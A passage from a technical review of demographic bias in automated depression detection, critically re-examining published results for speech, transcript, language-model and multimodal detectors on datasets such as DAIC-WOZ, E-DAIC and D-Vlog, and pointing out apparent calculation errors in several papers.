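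The average F1 on the 35 development interviews rose from 0.619 to 0.646 for mel-spectrograms, from 0.646 to 0.660 for raw audio and from 0.686 to 0.692 for wav2vec 2.0. These are small gains on a set with 12 depressed people, and the team chose λ by trying several values and keeping the best. The separability of speakers in the network's internal features fell by only 3% to 15%, so most of the identity information remained.

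Ravi and colleagues repeated the experiment on CONVERGE, a collection of interviews with Chinese women, using 1,185 speakers for training and 507 for testing. The F1 started much higher, at 0.83 to 0.91, and improved by up to 0.03. They suspect that wav2vec 2.0 also captured the acoustics of the room, which may partly explain the high scores.

*Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals* (Wang, Ravi and Alwan, 2023) applied the penalty more strongly to the network's first layers than to later ones. Its best model had an F1 of 0.735 on DAIC-WOZ and identified speakers half as accurately as before. In the stricter comparison by Yeh and colleagues, adversarial removal raised accuracy on new speakers for three of six models and lowered it for the other three.

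Removing information about a speaker's identity may also remove signs of depression. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics*, tested whether numerical profiles built to recognise speakers also help to detect depression, and concluded that some of the same voice features carry information about both identity and depression. In the Chinese study, the link between voice features and depression was partly genetic, so some lasting features of a voice may indicate a predisposition to depression. A network that discards them could miss information about risk.

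Disentanglement does not necessarily remove gender either. Suppose a network keeps no information about the 107 training speakers except their gender. An adversary that guesses at random among speakers of the right gender would name the correct speaker 2 times in 107, compared with 1 in 107 for a blind guess. By the usual test, the network would have hidden the speakers' identities almost perfectly, but it could still flag women more often than men. Neither Ravi and colleagues nor Yeh and colleagues report their results by gender, and CONVERGE contains no men.

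## Experiments on interview transcripts and language models

Transcripts contain no pitch or formants, so a detector that uses only transcripts cannot infer a speaker's sex from their voice. It may still infer sex, race and background from what people talk about and how they phrase it. Junias and colleagues compared two kinds of language model on the DAIC-WOZ interviews by gender and race.

### A small model and a large one

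The smaller model, Mental-RoBERTa, has about 110 million parameters and was first trained on text about mental health. The team trained it further on the interviews, which they cut into overlapping passages of 300 words. The model classified each passage, and the majority label became the participant's label. The team tested it by five-fold cross-validation, with no participant in more than one fold.

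The larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, received no extra training. Its prompt contained one, three or five interviews with their labels, followed by the interview to classify. The team repeated each set-up 20 times.

Before any bias mitigation, Mental-RoBERTa flagged 39% of the depressed men and 53% of the depressed women. It flagged 71% of the depressed White participants and 46% of the depressed Black participants, but none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. Its scores imply that it flagged no Hispanic participants without depression either.

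With one example and a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women. Much of its gain over Mental-RoBERTa came from flagging more people. The published scores imply that it flagged 36% of healthy men and 23% of healthy women, compared with 5% and 8% for Mental-RoBERTa. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.67 to 0.69 for men and from 0.73 to 0.79 for women.

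The labels may also be wrong for some participants. Junias and colleagues count 42 depressed people among 186 participants, but the complete dataset has 57, and excluding three participants cannot explain a gap of 15. The official files mark 42 people as depressed in the training and development sets alone, before the correction to participant 409. Junias and colleagues therefore seem to have counted the 14 depressed people in the test set as healthy. If so, about one in ten of the participants they labelled healthy was depressed, and a model would have scored worse for correctly identifying these people.

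The two models' results may also not be directly comparable. The precision scores imply that about 28% of the women and 18% of the men in Mental-RoBERTa's test were labelled depressed, compared with about 37% and 22% in GPT-4o-mini's.

### Training against the gap

The team tried to close Mental-RoBERTa's gaps with worst-group loss and with a penalty on differences between groups. The table gives each group's TPR and FPR, with the FPRs calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

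| Group | Depressed people | No mitigation (TPR / FPR) | Worst-group loss (TPR / FPR) | Fairness penalty (TPR / FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19 | 0.39 / 0.05 | 0.73 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.65 |
| Women | 23 | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.82 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.63 |
| White | 21 | 0.71 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.84 |
| Black | 9 | 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.84 |

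The penalty came closest to equal TPRs, but only because the model flagged nearly everyone. Junias and colleagues reasonably prefer worst-group loss, but its benefit by gender is smaller than it looks from the TPRs alone. With it, the model found nearly twice as many depressed men but also wrongly flagged about six times as many healthy men, so balanced accuracy for men rose by only 0.04. Lowering the decision threshold might have had much the same effect.

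The gender results also mix two changes, so either the loss function or the sub-sampling could have caused the improvement. Precision before mitigation is consistent with the full set of participants, while precision afterwards is consistent with the balanced subset of 76 people. The results by race do not have this problem, because the team did not balance the data by race. In those results, worst-group loss increased both missed cases and false alarms for White participants.

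Junias and colleagues also read a few of the interviews that Mental-RoBERTa misclassified. They suspect that it flagged one healthy man as depressed because he made religious remarks and spoke of being nervous, and one healthy Hispanic participant because of informal phrases such as "normal kid stuff". These are guesses about individual cases, and nobody has checked whether such language causes more false alarms in one group than another.

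### Prompts and examples

Developers cannot easily change how GPT-4o-mini learns, but they can change its instructions, so the team compared three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a label based on the conversation. The guided prompt added signs to look for, such as frequent use of "I", negative emotion words and repetition. The third prompt added an instruction to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally whatever their gender, race or other protected characteristics.

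| Examples | Prompt | TPR, men / women | FPR, men / women | Precision, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.67 |
| 1 | Guided | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.63 |
| 1 | Guided, equal treatment | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.63 |
| 3 | Plain | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.37 / 0.69 |
| 3 | Guided | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.67 |
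| 3 | Guided, equal treatment | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.66 |
| 5 | Plain | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.64 |
| 5 | Guided | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.50 |
| 5 | Guided, equal treatment | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.30 / 0.52 |

Junias and colleagues conclude that the equal-treatment instruction reduced gender bias when the prompt had one example. They write that the gap in TPR was statistically significant with the other two prompts but not with this one. However, their table gives p-values of 0.070 and 0.088 for the other two, so neither gap was significant at the usual 5% level. The gap shrank from 7 points to 3, a change equivalent to less than one depressed man out of 19. Adding two more examples to the plain prompt, with no mention of fairness, shrank it to 2 points.

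GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged healthy men as depressed more often than healthy women in all nine set-ups, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and no prompt closed the gap. Hu and colleagues' uncorrected speech models showed the opposite pattern, with more false alarms among women.

Precision was also far lower for men than for women throughout. With the plain prompt and one example, it was 0.38 for men and 0.67 for women. Part of this gap comes from the lower rate of depression among the men. If men had been depressed at the same rate as women, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.55 for men. The rest of the gap comes from the extra false alarms among men.

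When given five examples with guidance, the model did worse for both men and women, flagging more than half of the healthy men and about half of the healthy women as depressed. A list of symptoms and several worked examples may make the model more likely to predict depression.

The results by race reversed the order seen with Mental-RoBERTa. With one example and the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy was 0.84 for Black, 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for White participants. The TPRs of Black and White participants differed by 26 percentage points, equivalent to a little over two of the nine depressed Black participants. Using five examples and the equal-treatment instruction cut that gap to 14 points, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.74 for Black and 0.62 for White participants. Junias and colleagues conclude that neither prompts nor extra examples reduced racial disparities effectively.

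Telling a model to ignore race can only correct errors caused by its response to a person's race. It doesn't help people who describe low mood in ways unfamiliar to the model.

### Newer models

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, now several model generations old, and four other models on 555 interviews about stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask about psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians gave every participant a separate structured diagnostic interview and diagnosed major depression in 81 people. The table gives each model's accuracy at identifying it.

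| Model | Men | Women | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

All five models were more accurate for men, but accuracy is a poor measure here because only 14.6% of participants were depressed. A program that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. If depression was twice as common among the women as among the men, that program would be right for about 90% of men and 81% of women. GPT-4.1 Mini scored almost the same, so its 9-point gap could arise even if it recognised depression equally well in both groups.

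The gaps for LLaMA 3 (17 points) and DeepSeek (13 points) are too wide for that explanation alone to account for. Under the same assumption, 72% accuracy for women means these models flagged more healthy women than depressed ones.

All five models were also less accurate for non-White participants, by 3 to 8 points. Zhu and colleagues merged all the non-White groups into one because each was small. The merged group had about 120 people, perhaps 18 of them depressed if the rate matched the whole sample. A modest difference in depression rates between White and non-White participants could again produce gaps of this size.

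Zhu and colleagues also examined the short explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. When the model missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress, its explanation often listed clear symptoms alongside remarks that the person was coping, functioning well or had support. They caution that these explanations are not direct evidence of how the model reached its answer. If the pattern holds for depression, the model would tend to miss people who stress how well they are managing. Hall and colleagues' account of the "strong Black woman" stereotype suggests that this could affect Black women.

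### English, Spanish and Dutch

All these interviews were in English. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from a long-term study of people with major depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants spoke about something they were looking forward to in the coming week and completed the PHQ-8. The task was to distinguish recordings made when someone scored 10 or more from those made when they scored lower. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, which averaged only about 30 words.

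The team tested seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They used each model to turn the text into numbers, rather than asking it questions, and trained a small classifier on the result. They avoided later GPT models because that would have meant processing patients' data on OpenAI's servers.

The researchers balanced the data by age, by gender or by both to see whether this changed the models' performance. Balancing by gender made no significant difference for any model. There was a significant change for one model, MentalBERT, when the data were balanced by age, and for six of the seven when they were balanced by both. MentalBERT's balanced accuracy also differed by about 20 points between women and men. The researchers link this gap to its training on posts from Reddit, whose users are mostly male.

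These comparisons probably reflect sample size as well as demographics. The paper states that every experiment used 208 recordings, but the English scores suggest otherwise. The unbalanced scores are all exact multiples of 1/266, and nearly all the age-balanced ones are exact multiples of 1/32, so the test sets probably contained 266 and 32 recordings. With 32 recordings, a balanced accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so balancing could appear to help or harm a model by chance.

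Perez-Toro and colleagues report that the models generally did best in English, followed by Spanish and Dutch. But in the unbalanced data, which had larger test sets, average balanced accuracy was about 68% in Spanish, 62% in English and 61% in Dutch. The Spanish test set seems to have had only 66 recordings, so the order of the languages remains uncertain.

### Changing only the stated identity

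All the studies so far compare different people, so a gap can have several causes. GPT-4o-mini may flag more healthy men because it treats men differently, or because the healthy men in DAIC-WOZ describe harder lives, for example if more of them are veterans. A counterfactual test separates the two explanations by giving the model the same transcript twice, once stating that the speaker is a woman and once that the speaker is a man. Only the stated gender changes, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from it.

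The counterfactual test also makes better use of small datasets. All 57 depressed participants in DAIC-WOZ can be tested once under each gender label and once under each race label, so the three depressed Hispanic participants no longer limit the sample. But a White participant's transcript labelled "Hispanic" still contains a White participant's words. A model can pass the test perfectly and still miss most depressed Hispanic people because it does not recognise how they describe their illness. Developers therefore need group-wise error rates to identify who is harmed and counterfactual tests to help find the cause.

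*Underneath the Numbers* (2024), an early study of gender fairness in language models that predict depression, found no earlier work on fairness in mental health that had used large language models. In the same year, Wang et al. added demographic descriptions to the texts in eight mental-health datasets, producing 60 versions of each text. According to *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, the ten models tested generally did well across gender and age, but their performance varied with religion and nationality. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. Wang et al. also asked the models to check their own answers for bias, which cut GPT-4's gap in error rates on a dataset about stress from 38 points to 32.

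Later tests have compared the models' treatment advice as well as their diagnoses. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave four models ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was unstated, implied or stated to be African American. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but the treatment advice often changed. According to TechTarget, Claude suggested guardianship (having someone else make decisions for the patient) in depression cases only when the prompt stated the patient's race. Ten cases are too few to show how often such changes happen, but an audit of only the "depressed" or "not depressed" labels would have missed them.

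Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that auditors rarely compare how often answers change when the patient's group changes to how often they change when the same question is repeated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, reports that adding a demographic description to medical exam questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), but some of those changes may be random.

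Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, measured this random variation for depression by giving four low-cost models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, 120 demographic profiles with no symptoms and asking for each person's likely PHQ-8 answers. When he repeated the same prompt, one simulated patient in five moved across the threshold between watchful waiting and treatment. For such a model, a counterfactual audit in which 20% of answers changed would therefore not be evidence of bias. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero greatly reduced the variation in GPT-4o-mini but made no measurable difference to GLM-4.7, so auditors have to measure the variation for each model by running the unchanged prompt repeatedly.

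Keough's models also show how a language model scores a group before it reads anything the person says. They gave every group scores 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than US survey data predict. The average difference between women and men was 0.8 points, close to the 0.9 in the survey. Black adults scored 0.3 points higher than White adults in the survey, but 0.1 points lower in the simulations. Poverty had the largest effect, with scores 5.5 points too high for low-income people and 2.8 points too high for high-income people.

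A model that passes a bias test with stated identities may still react to indirect signals of identity, such as a name or a remark about church. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to avoid bias towards explicit demographic attributes, so tests that use indirect signals may now matter more. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes a method that changes the model's internal representation of the patient's demographics instead of the wording of the prompt. The model in that study rated Black patients as at higher risk of depression than White patients.

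### Shortcuts in the interviews

A detector can also treat groups unequally without reacting to identity, if it relies on an interview feature that is more common in one group. Ellie's questions in DAIC-WOZ may be such a feature. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on either the participants' words or Ellie's words alone. On the 35 development interviews, a keyword-based model had an average F1 of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. Longformer, a language model for long texts, scored 0.72 and 0.84.

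Ellie's words are informative because the operator asked follow-up questions. If a participant had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie might ask how long ago, whether they still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. The model learned to use these questions as a cue. Longformer did as well on the second half of the interviews as on the full interviews, but its score dropped to 0.60 on the first half, which comes before most of the questions about mental health.

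The shortcut worked less well on new people. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, Watawana and colleagues found that Longformer scored 0.53 with Ellie's words and 0.68 with the participants' words. The keyword model still did slightly better with Ellie's words, at 0.62 against 0.59.

Neither team reported results by gender or race. At the treatment rates in Brody and Hughes's survey, a model that flagged people only when Ellie's questions revealed recent therapy would find about 43% of depressed women and 33% of depressed men, even without information about gender.

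This may have contributed to Junias and colleagues' results, because they kept questions and answers together in the passages they gave Mental-RoBERTa. Retraining it without Ellie's lines would show whether the gaps narrow.

The second shortcut is negative wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DepFlow*, used a language model to classify 9,234 statements by participants in the DAIC-WOZ training set. Among depressed participants, 36.2% of statements were negative and 30.0% positive, compared with 30.2% and 35.2% among healthy participants. Li and colleagues call this a strong link, but with a difference of only six points, a single negative statement is weak evidence that the speaker is depressed. Wording is more useful over a whole interview, since the average participant contributed about 86 statements.

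Negative talk is a real sign of depression, so a detector can reasonably use it, but some people hide their depression behind cheerful or neutral language. In Rai and colleagues' Facebook study, topics such as self-criticism and despair were associated with depression only among White participants. If the same were true in interviews, a detector that relied on negative wording would miss depressed Black people more often. GPT-4o-mini's high balanced accuracy for Black participants is evidence against this, though only nine of them were depressed.

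Li and colleagues tried to weaken the link between depression and negative words by generating artificial speech that combined a depressed participant's way of speaking with positive or neutral words. Adding this speech to the training data raised the average F1 scores of three speech detectors from 0.48 to 0.53, 0.51 to 0.58 and 0.53 to 0.55. The method cannot help a detector that uses only transcripts, because the artificial transcripts of depressed people would contain no sign of depression.

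Adding artificial statements could also widen the gender gap in speech detectors. To balance the levels of severity, Li and colleagues generated 194 artificial statements for each severely depressed participant but only two for each moderately depressed one. Six of the seven severely depressed people in DAIC-WOZ are women, so much of the added depressed speech may be in women's voices. The team did not report whether their detectors then flagged women more often.

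## Experiments combining face, voice and words

Someone who chooses cheerful words may still speak slowly or look away, so many developers give a detector sound, text and video together, mostly to improve accuracy. The combination can also narrow or widen gaps between demographic groups, depending on how the detector merges the data and which group each type of data works better for.

### How a detector merges channels

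Early fusion puts the features of every channel into one list and trains a single model on it. Late fusion trains a model for each channel and combines their outputs, for example by averaging. In learned fusion, another network learns how much weight to give each channel. *D-Vlog* (Yoon, 2022) used cross-attention, which compares moments in the sound with moments in the picture and gives more weight to those that help the prediction.

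Late fusion is the easiest method to work through by hand. Suppose a voice model scores depressed men 0.6 on average and healthy men 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. It scores women 0.1 higher than equally ill men. The developer averages this score with one from a second channel that is equally informative and makes independent errors, then flags everyone above 0.5.

| Second channel | TPR, men / women | FPR, men / women |
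|---|---|---|
| None (voice alone) | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
| No bias | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.24 / 0.36 |
| Also scores women 0.1 higher | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.24 / 0.50 |
| Scores women 0.1 lower | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

Adding an unbiased second channel reduces the bias of the first, and adding one with the opposite bias cancels it. If both channels score women too high, averaging them removes random error but leaves the shared bias. The gap in false alarms between women and men then grows from 19 to 26 percentage points, even though the detector is more accurate overall.

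The effects of early and learned fusion are harder to predict, because training sets the weights. If women in the training data are depressed more often than men, a network can lower its error by relying on whichever channel reveals gender most clearly.

### The same models in China and the United States

In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) trained the same seven simple classifiers on data from 78 people in the Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus (CMDC) and from the 275 people in E-DAIC. They tried every combination of sound, text and video, using five-fold cross-validation with the same mix of gender and diagnosis in each fold. The table gives the results for a small neural network, their best model overall. The flagging ratio is the women's flagging rate divided by the men's.

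| Channels | China: accuracy | China: flagging ratio | US: accuracy | US: flagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Text | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Video | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| Sound and text | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Sound and video | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| Text and video | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| All three | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.03 |

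At face value, the same model and channel can produce different gender gaps in China and the United States. With sound alone, all seven classifiers flagged Chinese women less often than Chinese men, at 0.44 to 0.75 times the men's rate. The American ratios were 0.81 to 1.00. A naive Bayes classifier using sound and text flagged women at 0.43 times the men's rate in China and 1.58 times the men's rate in the United States.

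Cameron and colleagues suggest that extra channels narrowed the range of ratios in China by giving the classifiers more information, but the people tested also changed. Their statistical tests on video features cover only 45 of the 78 participants, and every accuracy they report for combinations that include video is consistent with a test on 45 people. The rise from 0.69 with sound to 1.00 with sound and video may therefore come from leaving out 33 people. The Chinese sound-and-text results are also hard to interpret as bias. Logistic regression classified 98% of participants correctly but still had a ratio of 0.57. One or two errors cannot produce that ratio, so it must reflect the make-up of the sample or the averaging of small folds.

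The American flagging ratios may compare how often the network called women and men healthy, rather than depressed. With 66 depressed people out of 275 and an accuracy of 0.68, the F1 for depression cannot exceed about 0.60, but the published F1 for all three channels is 0.80. That figure fits the F1 for recognising healthy people, which would mean that the network found no more than about 20 of the 66 depressed participants. The team may have calculated the flagging ratios for the same class.

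Cameron and colleagues do not attribute the differences to culture. The Chinese interviewers asked 12 clinician-approved questions, while the E-DAIC conversations were looser. In the Chinese data, the sound features differed between depressed and healthy people on every question tested, whereas in E-DAIC only gaze direction did. The Chinese classifiers had a clearer signal, and the study cannot separate the effect of the interview from that of the country.

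### Gender bias in vlogs

D-Vlog contains 961 YouTube video diaries, 639 by women and 322 by men. The collectors found the videos with search keywords, and four trained annotators labelled 555 of them "depressed". The labels therefore depend on self-disclosure, as in the Twitter collections. D-Vlog is much larger than the interview collections, but nobody gave the speakers a questionnaire or a clinical interview.

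Meyberg (2024), in *Use your words*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, reports that the dataset creators' model worked better for men, although the data contained twice as many women. A 2023 audit by Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues confirmed the gap, and none of the three mitigation methods they tried removed it. They suspected either a fault in how the features were prepared or a real difference in how women and men show depression.

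Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes, in *FairReFuse*, tried to fix the problem with a detector that uses sound and video but no text. It works in three steps:

1. For each channel, the program averages the internal features of the women in the training data, and does the same for the men.
2. For each new recording, it blends the two averages, weighting them by their similarity to the recording and by each gender's share of the training data. The channel's network predicts depression from the recording and the blend.
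3. A "referee" receives each channel's prediction and a consistency score, which compares the prediction with those for the five most similar people. It then makes the final decision.

The second step approximates what statisticians call a back-door adjustment. It treats gender as a confounder, a factor that influences both the recording and the features the network learns, and averages over it:

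adjusted prediction = sum over genders of (prediction given the recording and that gender's features × share of people of that gender)

The program needs gender labels for training but not for a new person.

The consistency score represents individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. However, the referee can make little use of it because it is a single linear layer, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights. If a person's voice prediction disagrees with those of similar speakers, the referee can raise or lower the final score, but it cannot give the voice channel less weight for that person. It is also trained only to predict correctly, with no fairness term.

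The table shows F1, flagging ratio and TPR ratio at each stage. Both ratios appear to have the less represented gender in the numerator, which is men in D-Vlog and women in the two interview sets.

| Model | D-Vlog | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 0.63 / 1.07 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.38 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.64 |
| Video alone | 0.64 / 1.23 / 1.42 | 0.53 / 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.58 / 0.65 |
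| Plain fusion | 0.59 / 0.92 / 1.23 | 0.53 / 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.87 / 0.84 |
| Fusion with gender adjustment | 0.62 / 1.29 / 1.11 | 0.59 / 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.84 / 0.86 |
| Adjustment and referee | 0.70 / 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.57 / 22.58 / 1.08 | 0.60 / 18.60 / 1.05 |

On D-Vlog, the sound model found depressed men less often than depressed women, while the video model found depressed women less often. Plain fusion scored 1.23, between the two models, so their biases partly cancelled. The full method brought every fairness measure close to 1 and had the highest F1.

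That F1 is less impressive than it looks, because 58% of the vlogs are labelled "depressed" and flagging every vlog would score 0.73. If the published precision (0.61) and TPR (0.82) refer to depressed speakers, as the F1 suggests, the detector also flagged roughly 72% of the healthy speakers. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 0.55, and flagging so many people limits how large a gap between groups can be.

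The flagging ratios of 22.58 and 18.60 for the merged models on the two interview sets look disastrous, but they are best ignored because the calculation must contain a fault. Cheong and colleagues blame small denominators, which do not explain the ratios. Depression is almost equally common among the women and men in the DAIC-WOZ test set, so a detector with similar TPRs and FPRs for both must flag them at similar rates. A simpler method in the same comparison, which uses whichever channel is most confident, had a ratio of 284.78, although the largest finite ratio possible with 24 women and 23 men is 23.

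In the later *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2025) first trained networks without labels to produce similar internal representations of a person's sound and video, then trained a detector on top. Their best version had a combined fairness score of 0.86 on D-Vlog (1 is ideal), compared with 0.04 for the method they started from.

The combined score includes an "equal opportunity" ratio, the true positive rate for women divided by that for men, which seems to be miscalculated. In most rows of the D-Vlog results, this ratio is 2.2 times the flagging ratio. One version of the method has the accuracy (0.58) and F1 (0.73) of a model that flags every vlog. Such a model finds every depressed woman and man, so its equal opportunity ratio must be 1, but the published value is 2.21. The column seems to divide the number of women flagged by the number of men flagged, without allowing for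 the greater number of women. Ratios of 1.40 to 2.38 for ordinary fusion models are therefore not evidence that those models find depressed women more easily.

### Predicting the eight symptoms separately

Most detectors predict a single label. In *U-Fair*, Cheong and colleagues had a network with sound, video and text predict the answer to each PHQ-8 question, and then added up the answers to decide whether to flag the person. They reasoned that some questions are harder to predict for women and others for men, so they gave each combination of gender and question its own uncertainty, σ:

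loss = average over genders of the sum over questions of (error / σ² + log σ)

The network learns σ along with its other parameters. A large σ shrinks the penalty for errors on a question, and the log term stops the network from making every σ huge. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best σ² is twice the error, so each question's weight, 1/σ², halves when its error doubles. Worst-group loss does the opposite and focuses training on the group with the largest error. On E-DAIC, the question about tiredness ended up with a weight of 0.91 for women and 0.60 for men, while the one about concentration had 0.61 for women and 0.89 for men. If men's tiredness is hard to predict because the training data is poor, the method gives it less weight.

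The table compares four versions. The ratios are women's rates divided by men's.

| Version | DAIC-WOZ: accuracy / F1 | DAIC-WOZ: flagging / TPR ratio | E-DAIC: accuracy / F1 | E-DAIC: flagging / TPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question on its own | 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| Eight questions together, equal weights | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.45 | 1.25 / 0.81 |
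| Weights by uncertainty, both genders pooled | 0.82 / 0.29 | 1.23 / 1.70 | 0.87 / 0.27 | 3.86 / 2.31 |
| U-Fair | 0.80 / 0.54 | 1.06 / 1.46 | 0.90 / 0.45 | 1.67 / 1.00 |

Cheong and colleagues conclude that U-Fair improves fairness and largely avoids the usual loss of accuracy. It clearly improves on the version with pooled uncertainties, but that version had made the gaps much worse. Its results are mixed when compared with equal weights. On DAIC-WOZ, the flagging ratio moved closer to 1, but the TPR ratio moved further from 1, going from 0.78 to 1.46. On E-DAIC, the opposite happened. F1 barely changed on either dataset.

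The published gains in accuracy cannot be right. The E-DAIC test set has 56 people, 17 of them depressed. U-Fair's TPR there is 0.45, so it missed about nine depressed people, and even with no false alarms its accuracy could not exceed 0.84, yet the published figure is 0.90. On DAIC-WOZ, the version with pooled uncertainties has the same problem, because its precision of 0.22 implies about 21 false alarms among 47 people, too many for an accuracy of 0.82. The paper also gives two sets of DAIC-WOZ scores for U-Fair, and the second (precision 0.52, TPR 0.60, F1 0.57) is identical to the scores published for FairReFuse.

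The TPR ratios on DAIC-WOZ are also based on only seven depressed people of each gender.

### Are the error margins equally reliable?

Some models predict a severity score with a range around it, such as 4 to 15 points. If the range is too narrow for one group, doctors will be overconfident about that group's results. In *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, Li and Zhou (2025) checked how often the true score fell inside the range for women and men, aiming for at least 90% in each group. Their models used video or voice alone.

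Li and Zhou start from a standard technique, conformal prediction. A network predicts a low and a high estimate for each person. The method then measures how far the true scores of a separate calibration group fall outside those estimates, and widens every range just enough to include the true scores of 90% of that group. This guarantees 90% coverage overall but not for each gender. Li and Zhou therefore narrow the ranges of the gender with the highest coverage and widen those of the gender with the lowest. At each step, they make the change where narrowing removes the most width or widening adds the least.

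On DAIC-WOZ, the usual method covered 93.1% of women and 95.3% of men, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. The adjusted method covered 92.2% and 92.7%, a gap of 0.5 points. In MODMA, a Chinese collection of 52 people, the adjustment reduced the gap between younger and older participants from 2.5 points to 0.7.

These differences are too small to matter to a patient. The DAIC-WOZ test set has 24 women, so each one accounts for about four points of coverage. The published rates must therefore be based on audio segments or averaged over repeated runs, neither of which increases the number of people tested. The adjusted ranges also average almost 20 points wide on a 24-point scale, so they are of very little use to a doctor.

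Even with equal coverage, the predicted ranges can also be less useful for one group. In MODMA, the voice model's average error was 7.8 points for women and 5.9 for men, so covering both groups equally often may require a wider range for women. The published results include only the average width for both groups combined.

### Coaching sessions with 11 people

Some multimodal datasets are even smaller. Cheong, Spitale and Gunes proposed a data augmentation method in 2023 for a small set of wellbeing coaching conversations, and in 2024 they compared coaching by humans and robots. *FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) ran tests on 44 weekly sessions in which 11 people talked to a wellbeing coach. The labels came from a questionnaire about positive and negative mood, so they do not indicate depression.

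One study gave two small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, a written list of measurements of each person's face, voice and words, along with the person's gender and race. Qwen2-VL flagged as depressed 39 of the 41 sessions that could be scored. Because it flagged nearly everyone, its true positive rate differed by only 0.07 between genders.

The team then prompted the models to ignore demographics, reason step by step and apply the same standard to everyone. Qwen2-VL flagged 6 of 34 scored sessions, and its gender gap in TPR rose to 0.42. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the racial gap fell from 0.33 to zero, but its predictions became slightly worse than chance, which Chiang and colleagues rightly treat as a failure. With about four sessions per person, the gaps could also reflect one or two people whose sessions the models misclassified every week.

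### Do extra channels narrow the gap?

The clearest way to measure the effect of each channel is to add one at a time and keep everything else the same. Chiang and colleagues did this on the E-DAIC test set. They used the language part of each vision-language model to convert the transcripts into numerical features, combined these with voice and face features by early fusion, and trained a small classifier on the result.

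| Channels | Qwen2-VL: accuracy | Qwen2-VL: TPR gap | Phi-3.5-Vision: accuracy | Phi-3.5-Vision: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Text and voice | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Text and face | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

Adding face and voice to text doubled the gap for one model and more than halved it for the other, and it lowered accuracy for both. Labelling everyone healthy would be correct for 70% of these people. Only Phi-3.5-Vision with text alone did better, and it classified one more person correctly.

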